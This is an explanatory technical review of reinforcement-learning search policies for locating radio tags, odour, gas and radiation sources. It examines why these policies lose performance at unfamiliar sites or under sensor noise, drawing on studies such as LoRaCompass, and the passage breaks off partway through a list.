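# Reinforcement-learning search policies under domain shift and sensor noise: why they fail and what makes them robust

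## What is a learned search policy, and how is it trained?

A search policy is a rule for finding a hidden source with a moving sensor. The searcher may be a drone, a wheeled robot or a person on foot, and the source a radio tag, a gas leak, an odour or a piece of radioactive material. At each step, the rule takes all positions and readings so far and returns the next move or a decision to stop. People have written such rules by hand for decades. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) sets its weights, usually in a simulator. Such policies can search well where the signal behaves as it did in training, but often fail where it behaves differently or the readings are noisy.

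*LoRaCompass* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for one such search. Children, hikers and people with dementia can wear a small tag that broadcasts about once a minute over LoRa, a low-power radio protocol with a range of 1 to 5 km. When the wearer goes missing, a volunteer or a drone carries a receiver through the area. The map is divided into square cells 100 m wide, the distance someone moving at 50 m a minute covers between broadcasts if the tag transmits every two minutes. In each cell the receiver records one number, the received signal strength indicator (RSSI), on a scale from −30 dBm (strong) to −120 dBm (weak or absent). A server then returns north, east, south, west or stop. A search lasts at most 500 moves and succeeds if it ends within 100 m of the tag.

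### The search as a decision problem

The standard model for acting when the true situation is hidden is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For the tag search its parts are these:

- The state sₖ = uₖ − c is the offset between the searcher's cell uₖ at step k and the tag's cell c. The searcher knows uₖ from GPS. It does not know c, so it does not know the state.
- The action aₖ is one of the four moves or stop. It changes the state by one cell or leaves it alone. He and colleagues also let the searcher ignore the instruction now and then, since volunteers do.
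- The observation function P(v | u, c) gives the probability of reading v when the searcher is in cell u and the tag in cell c.
- The reward rₖ is +1 if the move brought the searcher closer to the tag, or if the searcher is already in the tag's cell, and −1 otherwise.
- The history is the list of all cells visited and all readings taken up to step k.

The policy π maps the history to an action. Training looks for the π that maximizes the expected total reward, E(Σ rₖ), where the sum runs over the steps of one search and the expectation is over tag positions and random readings. Other choices of reward express the same aim. For example, *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (Loisy and Heinonen, 2023) uses a reward of −1 for every step, so the total is minus the length of the search.

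Histories are awkward things to write a rule for. With ten signal levels and five actions, the number of possible histories can grow fiftyfold at each step. Celani and Panizon (2024), in a review of search algorithms for odour sources, describe the formal way out, which is to replace the history with a belief: a probability for each cell that the source is there. If the searcher knows the observation function, the belief keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision. After a reading v in cell u, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new belief b′:

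b′(c) = P(v | u, c) · b(c) / Σ P(v | u, c′) · b(c′)

The denominator sums over all cells c′ so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose only three cells remain possible and the receiver reads −80 dBm. The following update uses invented but plausible numbers for a built-up district.

| Possible cell of the tag | Belief before | Chance of reading −80 dBm | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
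| A, 100 m west | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| B, 400 m east | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| C, 900 m east | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The reading makes west more likely than east, which had 70% of the probability before. A real search repeats this update for every cell on the map at every step, or approximates it with a particle filter, which replaces the full table of probabilities with a set of weighted guesses.

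The third column is the weak spot because someone has to supply it, and no one can do that for a radio signal in an unsurveyed town.

### How reinforcement learning fits the policy

A learned policy doesn't need that column when it chooses an action, but its training still depends on readings that resemble the real ones. He and colleagues first fix a tag in place and collect readings from the cells around it to build a histogram of signal strengths for each cell. They then use the histograms as a simulator, which places a searcher in a random cell, draws a reading from that cell's histogram, feeds the history to the network, carries out the network's chosen action, and gives the reward. Vehicles collected 345,700 readings across five such sites, each 4 km by 4 km, and one site is enough for training.

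At first the network's moves are close to random. The training rule, policy gradient, then adjusts the weights so as to reduce

−E(Σ rₖ · log π(aₖ | history)).

Training makes a move more probable in similar histories if it earned +1, and less probable if it earned −1. After many simulated searches, the network prefers moves that tend to shorten the distance. Most versions of the method also credit a move with the rewards that come after it, so the policy can learn to take a useful detour. Other algorithms learn from rewards differently. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action and takes the highest, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one update can change the policy. Khan, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *Active Sensing with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Emitter Localization from RF Observations*, ran both on a search for a satellite-navigation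 jammer in a simulated industrial hall. PPO reached the jammer in 80.1% of trials and DQN in 76.3%, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters, though not hugely. After training, He and colleagues deploy the policy with its weights frozen.

The network needs memory because one reading gives almost no information about direction. A reading of −80 dBm could come from any cell in a ring around the tag, and reflections can produce it well away from that ring. Many designs use a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from step to step and updates it with each reading. When Khan and colleagues added one, the success rate rose for both algorithms. How much memory a search needs depends on the signal. *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (Piro, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) trains an odour searcher whose only internal variable is the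 time since it last detected an odour, although it also smooths its estimate of the wind over recent moments.

The simulator needs the tag's location to give a reward of +1 for a move towards it. In a real search nobody knows that location, so the reward is available only in training, and the deployed policy gets no signal that its last ten moves were bad. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Radiation Source Search* (2021) also uses the reward only to update the weights, not to choose moves.

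Some rewards, however, need only what the robot can measure. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), an earlier learned policy for finding LoRa tags from the air, uses received power as its reward, which a drone can measure anywhere. *Robotic Information Gathering With Reinforcement Learning Assisted by Domain Knowledge* (Wiedemann, Vlaicu and colleagues, 2021) compared both types of reward for locating gas leaks. One rewarded the robot for finding high concentrations in cells it had not yet visited, which requires only the sensor. Another rewarded it for reducing the error in an estimated gas map, which requires the true map. The robot trained on the true map did best, while the one trained on its own measurements roughly matched an existing hand-written strategy. As Wiedemann and colleagues point out, a measurable reward makes training possible outside the simulator. But a strong reading doesn't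 always mean the source is near, and Khan and colleagues chose a distance-based reward because reflections and noise make readings an unreliable guide to distance.

### Domain shift and sensor noise

Sensor noise is one of two things that can make a reading misleading. In the tag search, the receiver might read −80 dBm from one broadcast and −90 dBm from the next, although neither the searcher nor the tag has moved. This noise is the spread of the distribution P(v | u, c) for a fixed u and c, and averaging repeated readings reduces its effect. If single readings scatter by 8 dB and the errors are independent, the average of sixteen scatters by 2 dB. But at one reading every two minutes, sixteen readings take half an hour, which is a long time when somebody is lost.

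Readings taken 300 m from a tag might centre on −95 dBm among tower blocks but on −75 dBm across a park. This change in the distribution of readings is called domain shift, and averaging does not remove it. A hundred readings in the park would give a precise average near −75 dBm, but a policy trained among the tower blocks would still treat the tag as much closer than it is.

The three-cell example shows the damage. Suppose the site is really open ground, where a tag 100 m away would usually come in much stronger than −80 dBm. The probability of that reading might then be 0.20 if the tag is in cell A, 0.40 if it is in B and 0.50 if it is in C. The prior, the reading and the method of calculation are the same as before, but the probability is now 16% for A and 53% for C, so the right move is east.

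He and colleagues build this into their model by treating the tag's location as a hidden context that sets the observation function for the whole search. Their "site" is one tag position and its surroundings, so a tag on the far side of the same city is at a new site. The scale is even smaller indoors. In the hall that Khan and colleagues simulate, changing the layout changes the set of reflected paths and therefore the distribution of readings.

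### Gas, odour and radiation

Switching to a different sensor changes only the model's observation function. The simplest case is radiation, where the detector counts gamma rays and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. In the 2021 radiation study, if nothing blocks the line of sight, the mean count follows a formula from physics: the source intensity divided by the squared distance, plus a constant background. If an obstruction blocks the line of sight, the simulated detector receives only the background, so a strong source behind a wall looks the same as no source.

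Odour is harder to follow because moving air or water breaks it into random, disconnected patches, as Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman explain in *'Infotaxis' as a strategy for searching without gradients*. A searcher some way off smells nothing most of the time and detects the odour only briefly. This makes climbing the concentration gradient practically useless, as *Optimal trajectories for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2024) notes. The timing of detections carries much of the information, and the wind gives a direction that a plain RSSI reading lacks. Researchers usually model the detections as independent Poisson counts whose mean depends on position. Celani and Panizon call this an obvious simplification, since real detections are correlated in space and time.

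Gas searches involve the same physics as odour searches, but the task sometimes differs. Wiedemann and colleagues simulate a smooth, steady gas cloud with random wind and one to five leaks, and the robot has to map the leaks rather than just reach one. Radio searches vary too. Khan and colleagues search for a jammer using four antenna elements, and the phase differences between them were more useful to the policy than signal strength.

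### The hand-written alternatives

A learned policy has to beat something, and three hand-written rules recur as yardsticks.

The exhaustive spiral ignores the readings and winds outwards from the start until it reaches the source, so an unfamiliar site can't mislead it. It is very slow, because the number of moves grows with the square of the distance to the source. For a tag 2 km due east, the direct path is 20 moves, while a spiral that enters every 100 m cell needs more than 1,500. Still, *Searching for a source without gradients* (2021) reports that in continuous space a spiral is provably the best path in the limit where the source is too faint to detect, if the source is more likely to be near the start than far from it.

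In cast-and-surge, a rule copied from flying insects, the searcher flies upwind when it smells the odour and sweeps from side to side across the wind when it loses it. The rule requires no map and almost no memory. Its limitation, according to *Fly navigational responses exploit plume-specific odor motion and gradient cues*, is that an insect can tell from the wind which way is upstream but not whether the plume lies to its left or right. A searcher looking for a radio tag has no wind to follow, so the rule has no obvious counterpart for that task.

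Infotaxis, which Vergassola and colleagues proposed in 2007, uses the belief to choose moves. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(c) · log₂ b(c). In the three-cell example, the reading lowers the entropy from 1.57 bits to 1.35 bits, a gain of 0.22 bits. For each possible move, infotaxis averages this gain over all the readings that might follow, and the searcher takes the move with the largest average. The rule favours gathering information, and once the searcher is certain where the source is, nothing in the formula directs it there. Space-aware infotaxis corrects this by adding the expected distance to the source to the quantity it minimises. *Olfactory pursuit* (2026) extends the original rule to a moving source and combines it with direct pursuit. All versions need the observation function to compute the belief.

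### Why learn a policy at all

The strongest reason to learn a search policy is that the observation function is unavailable. Nobody can write down how a radio signal fades across an arbitrary town, but vehicles can collect samples of it. Obstructions provide a similar reason. In the 2021 radiation study, the learned policy and a hand-written information-seeking rule performed comparably in open space. The study did not test the hand-written rule among obstructions because the rule's measurement model did not include them. The learned policy trained with at most five obstructions, and its median completion rate was above 95% in searches with up to seven.

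Better moves are a weaker reason to learn a search policy than one might expect. In the one-dimensional searches of the 2021 work on searching without gradients, near-optimal learned policies cut the mean search time by roughly 20 to 50% compared with infotaxis, but space-aware infotaxis, a one-line formula, performed almost as well as the learned policies.

Training a search policy takes a lot of computation, but each move afterwards takes only a single pass through a network, which matters on a small robot. In a 2023 benchmark of odour search, Loisy and Heinonen compared deep reinforcement learning with Sarsop and Perseus, two established solvers that approximate the best policy from a sample of beliefs. The learned policy took up to several days to train, while Sarsop needed a couple of hours, but it then ran about ten times faster than Sarsop's policy. It also found the source faster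 on average in three of the four test cases, both of those without wind and one of the two with it. In the other windy case, which had almost no detections, it did worse than both solvers and worse than plain infotaxis. Loisy and Heinonen suspect that the random exploration used in training is too shallow for such long searches, but they did not establish the cause.

However, the benchmark gave every method a large advantage because the searcher knew the exact observation function that generated its readings, in both training and testing. The results therefore compare how well the methods plan with a correct model, and do not show how any of them would perform with a wrong one.

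## How much worse do learned policies search at sites they were not trained on?

Training a policy at one site and running it at another directly measures how much a wrong model hurts its search. Researchers have done this with radio tags, simulated fields, odour plumes and household objects. Policies lost between none and more than half of their success rate at the new site, and their scores at the training site poorly predicted the size of the loss.

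### Radio tags at five sites

The most informative test is the tag search by He and colleagues, who trained each learned policy at one of their five sites and ran it at the other four. Both training and testing used their simulator of recorded readings. The success rates below are for searches that started up to 2 km from the tag.

He et al. compared their own policy, LoRaCompass, with CMIYC, the earlier learned policy from *Catch Me If You Can*, and with a Robbins–Monro rule, which needs no training. The rule looks for a stronger signal by comparing readings at a few points, and it allows for noise in them. A similar rule that does not allow for noise found the tag in about 25% of searches. A ranging method, which converts signal strength into distance and heads for the estimated position, found it in about 3%.

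The table gives the percentage of searches that ended within 100 m of the tag. An asterisk marks a policy's own training site.

| Test site | Robbins–Monro | CMIYC, trained at site 1 | CMIYC, trained at site 2 | LoRaCompass, trained at site 1 | LoRaCompass, trained at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 68.3* | 32.2 | 99.6* | 93.6 |
| 2 | 47.7 | 38.5 | 65.4* | 91.0 | 98.1* |
| 3 | 43.9 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
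| 4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 94.6 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 36.8 | 35.7 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

CMIYC found the tag in 68.3% of searches at site 1, where it was trained, and in an average of 37.3% at the other four sites. When it was trained at site 2 instead, it succeeded in 65.4% of searches there and an average of 32.9% at the other sites. Nearly all of the loss comes from the change of site rather than from the training sites being easier. The version trained at site 2 succeeded in only 32.2% of searches at site 1, and both sites were in the middle of the difficulty range by their Robbins–Monro scores.

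CMIYC beats the Robbins–Monro rule by about 18 percentage points at either training site but loses to it in all eight tests at held-out sites. A team that tested only where it trained would choose the learned policy, and would then do worse at new sites than if it had used the Robbins–Monro rule, which needs no training data.

LoRaCompass, whose network receives a map of how the signal varies around the searcher, lost far less. Its success rate fell from 99.6% to an average of 94.0% when it was trained at site 1, and from 98.1% to 93.6% when it was trained at site 2. A large drop in success rate is therefore not inevitable, even with one training site. Failures still rose considerably, from 4 to about 60 per 1,000 searches with training at site 1.

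Most of the limitations of these figures favour LoRaCompass. He et al. designed this winning method and also ran the competing methods themselves, and developers usually know best how to tune their own system. They also chose LoRaCompass's map size and exploration settings by comparing success rates, which may have inflated its score slightly.

CMIYC was further handicapped by training on a single tag position. The full title of its paper describes it as deep meta-reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The 37% is a fair measure of what happens when someone trains a standard recurrent policy at one site, but it may badly understate what the same design could do after training at twenty sites.

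He and colleagues also did not test a policy trained by domain randomisation (training across many randomly varied simulations) or by distributionally robust RL (training for the worst case in a set of environments). They argue that robust methods often need demanding data collection or a highly controllable environment, which a tag search can't provide. They may be right that such a policy is impractical to train, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would search.

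Four held-out sites is a small sample. The published error margins, mostly one or two percentage points, come from repeating the searches ten times, so they don't measure how much the score would vary across a larger sample of towns. Even LoRaCompass performs worse when the search starts more than 2 km from the target, where the receiver often detects no signal and the search becomes close to a random walk.

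### Sources moved to another part of the map

A policy can also fail when the signal behaves as before and only the likely position of the source has changed. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Belief-Contraction-Driven Active Inverse Source Localization and Characterization*, using a simulated area of 25 by 25 units. Their searcher starts near one corner and looks for the source of one of seven kinds of field, such as gas, temperature or magnetism. It tracks its belief about the source with a particle filter and stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

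In the ordinary test, training and test sources come from the same large region. For the moved-region test, Shi and colleagues confined the training sources to a central square of 5 by 5 units and put the test sources in two other squares that touch it only at its corners. The equations for the field and the sensor stayed the same. A policy that chose its moves purely from the belief should still work in the new squares, but one that had learned to head for the middle of the map should not.

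After the move, the stop rate of AGDC-KLD, an earlier learned method, fell from about 90% to 45% on temperature fields, from 92% to 46% on gas fields and from 61% to 31% on energy fields. The stop rate is the share of searches that ended under the method's own stopping rule before time ran out, so it can include searches that stopped confidently in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues give no true success rate for AGDC-KLD after the move. The figures from before and after the move also appear to come from different training runs, because the ordinary test used sources spread over a much larger region. Part of the fall may therefore come from narrower training rather than from the move.

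The numbers are also oddly regular. In all seven fields, AGDC-KLD kept between 49.6% and 50.3% of its ordinary stop rate, and two of its variants kept 33% or 34%. With 1,000 test searches per setting, these ratios would normally vary by a percentage point or two by chance.

Shi and colleagues report conflicting results for their method, ATT-PFRL. In the table for moved sources, its stop rates are identical to the ordinary ones in all seven fields, which would mean no loss. Another table gives a stop rate of 91% after the move, down from 95%, and a true success rate of 85%, down from 92%, where success means that the final estimate lies within 1 m of the source. A third table gives a stop rate of 88% after the move. In a test where the source jumps to a new place mid-search, the scores for both methods also repeat the ordinary scores exactly on all three measures reported. The 85% is the most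 useful figure because it is based on the distance between the estimate and the source's true position, but someone should rerun the whole comparison before relying on it.

A smaller shift in source positions reduced performance much less in an older experiment. *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (Asano, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, trained two policies to locate three sound sources, then tested them with the sources spread 50% more widely. The reward, which measures the information gained about the positions, fell by 5% for one policy and 10% for the other. A random searcher lost 16%, so the wider spread made the task harder for any policy, and it isn't clear that the trained policies lost anything by being tested outside their training conditions. In a similar test with a chemical source, all three lost between 3% and 6%. The thesis gives inconsistent baseline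 scores in two of its tables, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Odour plumes in a different wind

Simulated wind allows a cleaner test because researchers can change its strength while keeping everything else the same. Piro and colleagues trained odour searchers in mild and strong wind. The average wind speed was equal to the typical size of the turbulent fluctuations in the mild wind, and twice that size in the strong wind. Local readings of wind direction are therefore often misleading in the mild wind. The searcher averaged its wind readings over a period called the wind memory, which ranged from 1 to 100 steps, and chose each move relative to that average.

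Policies trained in the mild wind lost essentially no performance when Piro and colleagues moved them to the strong wind, whatever their wind memory. Policies trained in the strong wind did badly in the mild wind if their wind memory was 10 steps or more, but held up better if it was 5 steps or fewer. Piro and colleagues' explanation is that a long average points reliably upwind in a strong wind, so policies trained there learn to depend on it. The average is less reliable in a mild wind, and policies trained there have to learn what to do when it is wrong.

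Piro and colleagues divide each reward by what the same policy earned in the wind it trained in, so "lost nothing" (a value of 1) means that the policy does as well in the new wind as in the old one. This doesn't show that it does as well as a policy trained for the new wind, but the gap can't be large, since policies tested in their own wind reach the source in about 90% of searches in the mild wind and at least 93% in the strong wind. Because these success rates are so close, the greater difficulty of the mild wind doesn't explain much of the loss when policies trained in the strong wind are tested in the mild one.

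Piro and colleagues also kept the wind the same and changed only the wind memory after training. In the mild wind, small changes reduced performance only slightly, but a policy trained with a memory of 1 step and run with 100, or the reverse, performed much worse. An engineer who adjusts the smoothing of a wind sensor after training can therefore cause a domain shift even if the robot stays at the same site.

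In *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence*, Rando, James and colleagues (2025) trained searchers in one simulated plume and tested them there and in five other conditions. One condition raised the detection threshold, which made detections rarer and the gaps between them longer. Two used air close to the ground, where the plume is smaller and fluctuates less. The other two used new simulations with obstacles in the flow, one with a smaller source and an even patchier plume.

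A searcher needs a routine for when it loses the odour. Rando and colleagues compared one learned routine with four hand-written ones: retracing recent steps, circling, cast-and-surge and random movement. Searchers did worse in plumes they were not trained on, but those that used the learned routine, retraced their steps or circled were still very likely to reach the source. In the patchiest plume, 91% of searchers with the learned routine reached it, and their paths were on average less than twice the shortest possible length. For comparison, in the training plume, a version that retraced its steps and used a fixed memory reached the source in 95% of searches.

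The learned routine earned the highest reward in the three new conditions away from the ground, while circling did best in the two near it. Circling may have done better there because the learned routine mostly sweeps from side to side and makes very few downwind moves, so a searcher that has overshot the source struggles to get back to the plume. Rando and colleagues suspect that the right places to turn downwind depend on the details of a particular plume. If so, a hand-written circling routine is somewhat slower where the learned routine was trained, but it assumes less about the site.

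These searchers started inside the plume, were given the average wind direction, and had up to 5,000 steps. They also measured odour strength relative to their own earlier readings, so a weaker source didn't automatically look like a more distant one. The small losses therefore show that a learned odour policy can transfer well under favourable conditions, but all the tests were in simulation.

### Object search in real homes

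Robots that look for household objects with a camera provide an older example, with real hardware. The robot has to find, say, a couch or a potted plant in a home it has never seen, and it must stop within 1 m of the object after at most 500 steps. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, ran three kinds of system in six real homes, with 60 searches each:

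- An end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera and depth images directly into moves, succeeded in 23% of searches.
- A modular system, which first draws a map labelled with the objects it recognises and then uses a learned policy to choose where on the map to explore, succeeded in 90%.
- A classical system, which draws the same map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area, succeeded in 80%.

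In simulation, the end-to-end system had scored 77%, the modular one 81% and the classical one 78%. The gap between the modular and classical systems in real homes is only six searches out of 60, which could be due to chance. The end-to-end system's drop from simulation to real homes is far too large to explain that way.

However, the two figures in the widely quoted fall from 77% to 23% come from different networks. Gervet and colleagues built four versions of the end-to-end system and tested them on the same ten searches in one real home and a simulated copy of it. They then ran the version that did best in the real home in all six real homes.

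| Version of the end-to-end system | Simulated benchmark | Simulated copy of one home | The real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Camera settings of the benchmark | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| 2. As 1, with the robot's own camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3. As 2, with object recognition trained on real images | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 4. As 3, trained by imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |

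The 77% is version 1's success rate in simulation, and the 23% is version 4's in the real world. Version 4, the system deployed on the robot, had scored 48% in simulation, so its success rate fell by about half. Version 1's fell from 80% to zero in the home that Gervet and colleagues had copied. Version 4 learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The three versions that used reinforcement learning succeeded in one of 30 real searches combined.

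This is a stronger test than most because the simulated copy had the same rooms, starting points and target objects as the real home. Success in the copy was close to success on the benchmark, so an unusually awkward home can't explain the failures. Gervet and colleagues attribute them to the difference between simulated and real images. The robot often detected the object but failed to stop near it, or repeatedly returned to places it had already searched.

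The four versions rank in the opposite order in the real home from their order in simulation, apart from a tie at zero. With ten searches per version, a difference between one success and three is weak evidence, but CMIYC's advantage over the Robbins–Monro rule also reversed outside the training site. In both cases, some of what raised the score in training was specific to the training data.

The modular system did better in real homes than in simulation because the simulated homes had flaws, such as badly reconstructed surfaces, that real homes don't have. Most of its remaining failures came from the depth sensor, which gave wrong readings on mirrors and television screens. The systems date from 2022, and computer vision has improved greatly since then, so the 23% is not an estimate of what a robot would achieve now.

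### What the size of the drop depends on

How much performance is lost at a new site depends on the policy as well as the site. With the same training data and the same four held-out sites, LoRaCompass kept 94% of its original success rate and CMIYC kept 55%. The most likely reason is that their networks receive different inputs. CMIYC works from the sequence of signal strengths, whose meaning changes from town to town, while LoRaCompass also receives the differences between readings across a map. The contrast between camera images and labelled maps in the home experiment also suggests that inputs matter. But neither comparison isolates their effect, because LoRaCompass also has a different training objective and a rule that pushes the searcher towards less visited cells, and the modular robot in the home experiment leaves its individual movements to a conventional planner.

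The loss in performance also depends on whether training covered the new conditions. When Asano widened the spread of the sources, many of the test positions were still within the range covered in training, and the losses were small. Shi and colleagues left no overlap between training and test conditions, and reported that AGDC-KLD's stop rate halved. Both experiments have weaknesses in their numbers, but one would expect larger losses when there is less overlap.

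Piro and colleagues found that policies lose more performance when they move from easy conditions to hard ones than when they move the other way. This difference can't fully explain the losses in radio search, because CMIYC's success rate fell by about half between sites of similar difficulty.

Rando and colleagues' odour-search policies learned mostly to move upwind after smelling something, which is sensible in almost any plume. This may also explain why they lost little performance in an unfamiliar one. A radio search has no such cue, so the 91% success rate in an unfamiliar plume is weak evidence of how a policy would do with a tag in an unfamiliar town.

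These results are not enough to predict how much worse a policy will search at a particular new site. Piro and colleagues describe their two winds by a single ratio, but He and colleagues give no comparable measure of how much their five sites differ. Without one, we can't tell whether a new town would be more similar to the training site than the other four were, or much less similar.

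## Why does a policy misread the signal at a new site, and which inputs avoid this?

Radio engineers often describe how a signal fades with the log-distance law:

RSSI = A − 10 · n · log₁₀(d)

Here d is the distance from the tag in metres, A is the reading at 1 m, and n is the path loss exponent, which sets how steeply the signal fades. In empty space n is 2, and buildings and trees usually raise it. Suppose A is −40 dBm at two sites that differ only in n. The same reading then means very different distances:

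| Reading | Distance where n = 2 | Distance where n = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −80 dBm | 100 m | 14 m |
| −95 dBm | 560 m | 37 m |
| −110 dBm | 3,160 m | 100 m |

A policy trained at the steep site (n = 3.5) can learn to stop at −110 dBm, because the tag is then about one cell away. At the open site (n = 2), it would stop at that reading more than 3 km from the tag. A policy trained at the open site can learn to stop at −80 dBm. At the steep site, the searcher might be in the tag's cell, 50 m away, and still never get a reading that strong.

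At both sites, the signal gets stronger on average as the searcher gets closer. This is true for any positive n, so a policy that relies on how the readings rank rather than on their levels could work at both.

### How much the law varies in practice

The two exponents in the table are illustrative, and differences between real cities can be smaller. Rademacher, Linka and colleagues (2021), in *Path Loss in Urban LoRa Networks*, put LoRa sensors on four garbage trucks in Bonn and collected about 112,000 usable readings over 230 days. Their best fit has an exponent of n = 1.58, while an earlier campaign in Oulu, Finland, found 2.65. Both fits give a loss of about 132 dB at the reference distance. If that distance is 1 km, a signal that has travelled 5 km in Bonn is as weak as one that has travelled 2.6 km in Oulu, so applying one city's fit in the other would misjudge the distance by a factor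 of about two, compared with thirty for the exponents in the table.

However, these fits probably understate how fast a typical signal fades. An exponent below 2 would mean that signals fade more slowly in Bonn than in empty space. Rademacher and colleagues found that the exponent was high when they used only short links and fell to about 1.6 as they added longer ones. Lost packets leave no reading, so the long links in such data are mostly those with an unusually clear path. *Exploring LR-FHSS Modulation for Enhanced IoT Connectivity* (2025) reports the same bias in city measurements of a LoRa variant, where the fitted model underestimates the loss near the edge of coverage.

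That campaign also shows why adding a constant to every reading won't correct the problem. A standard urban model, Okumura-Hata, underestimated the loss by 14 dB at 100 m and overestimated it by 7 dB at 5 km, so any offset that fixed one error would worsen the other.

Even within Bonn, absolute signal levels predict distance poorly. Readings scatter around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 9.9 dB, which corresponds to a factor of four in distance with Bonn's exponent. Much of the scatter comes from buildings that block or reflect the signal on particular paths, so averaging readings taken at one spot doesn't remove it.

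The height of the equipment also matters. In *Real-World LoRaWAN Performance and Propagation Modeling Using UAV, Helikite, and Vehicle-Based Measurements*, Vargas Villar, Singh and colleagues (2026) transmitted from a car, from a drone at 50 m and from a helikite (a cross between a kite and a balloon) at about 150 m and 300 m. The link was steadier from the helikite than from the car or drone. A drone flying over a town where vehicles collected the training data is therefore, in effect, at a new site. This shift may help. In field trials by He and colleagues, drone searches did better than searches on foot, which they attribute to milder reflections and fewer lost signals.

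### Why training does not remove the problem

At the open site, a policy could learn either of two rules. One stops as soon as the reading reaches −80 dBm. The other moves towards stronger readings and stops when the readings in all neighbouring cells are weaker. Both find the tag, so they earn nearly the same reward. If anything, the −80 dBm rule scores slightly higher, because it doesn't use moves to check the neighbours. Training can therefore favour the rule that fails at other sites, and more simulated searches at the same site won't change this, because n is the same in all of them.

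Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show the same effect with a guessing game. The player sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A wrong guess loses the player one point, and the player guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, whenever its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the game ended. A version that guessed at random after a first mistake did better, and so did one that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, because their first guess was right and they never needed a second.

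A search policy makes a similar mistake when it moves back and forth between two cells because it interprets a reading to mean that the tag is there. It has evidence that this interpretation is wrong, but training never rewarded it for using that evidence.

### The hidden identity of the site

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general argument. After training on a few sites, many different environments remain consistent with the training data. Let D be that data, M a possible environment, and P(M | D) the probability of M given D. Each search at a new site then works as if someone had drawn M from this distribution and kept the result secret. The expected return of a policy π at the new site is its average over the draw:

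J(π) = E over M ~ P(M | D) of J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is what the policy would earn in environment M. This is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the environment, and Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because more training sites would reduce the uncertainty. The identity stays hidden even if the sensors are perfect. In a tag search, it adds a second unknown, how the signal behaves here, to the tag's position.

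A small example from their proofs has two equally likely environments and three actions, and the player can repeat an action any number of times.

| Action | Reward in environment A | Reward in environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

The best policy in A always plays "switch 1" and the best policy in B always plays "switch 2". If the player doesn't know which environment it is in, either policy loses half a point per step on average. The best policy without memory is to stay, although staying is not the best action in either environment. So a method that picks or mixes the best policies for the individual environments would never choose to stay.

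The player can do much better if it has memory and can see its rewards. It can try "switch 1" once, keep using it if it earns a point, and change to "switch 2" if it doesn't. Over ten steps, this earns 8.5 points on average, from an expected −0.5 on the first step and +1 on each of the other nine.

A tag searcher can't see its rewards, but it can use its readings in the same way. Suppose it reads −110 dBm and doesn't know whether n is 2 (an open site) or 3.5 (a steep one). If it takes one 100 m step directly away from the tag, the level falls by 10.5 dB at the steep site, where the tag was 100 m away, but by only 0.3 dB at the open site, where it was more than 3 km away. Even a sideways step at the steep site changes the level by about 5 dB. A few moves would reveal the kind of site, though noise would increase the number needed. But if n never changes in training, learning to make this test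 doesn't increase the policy's reward.

There is some evidence that training a policy to adapt helps it find radio tags. In *Catch Me If You Can*, a policy trained for one fixed radio geometry needed 141 time slots to complete a search, and a version trained to adapt to new environments needed 50.

Random moves are no substitute for this kind of adaptation, and a policy should make them only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching path whose goal lies at either the far left or the far right. A good policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps to it. With ten forks, it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, it would reach the goal on only 19% of them.

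One remedy, LEEP, trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training environments, and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The tests used four video games in which earlier policies had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat standard PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below the untrained policy's score. LEEP avoided this decline.

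These are games with clean images, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much LEEP would help in radio search. A more basic limitation for the tag problem is that LEEP needs several training sites. If there is only one, every resample contains that same site, and the four policies differ only because of chance variation in training.

The argument doesn't apply if one policy is best in every environment that remains possible, because the searcher then doesn't need to know which one it is in. Choosing inputs that keep their meaning is an attempt to create this situation. For example, a policy can "move towards stronger readings" without estimating n. Ghosh and colleagues doubt that better inputs can fully solve the problem, and they show that a policy can be best in nearly all environments and still be a bad choice. For instance, an action with a reward of +1 in 99% of environments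 and −200 in the rest has an average reward of about −1 per step. Whether moving towards stronger readings is a good policy therefore depends on how often readings fail to get stronger closer to the source, and how badly the search goes when that happens.

### Three maps instead of a list of readings

In LoRaCompass, He and colleagues give the network three maps drawn from the search so far. All three are centred on the searcher:

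- The signal map gives the mean of all readings taken in each visited cell.
- The variation map gives the same means after subtracting the mean at the searcher's current cell.
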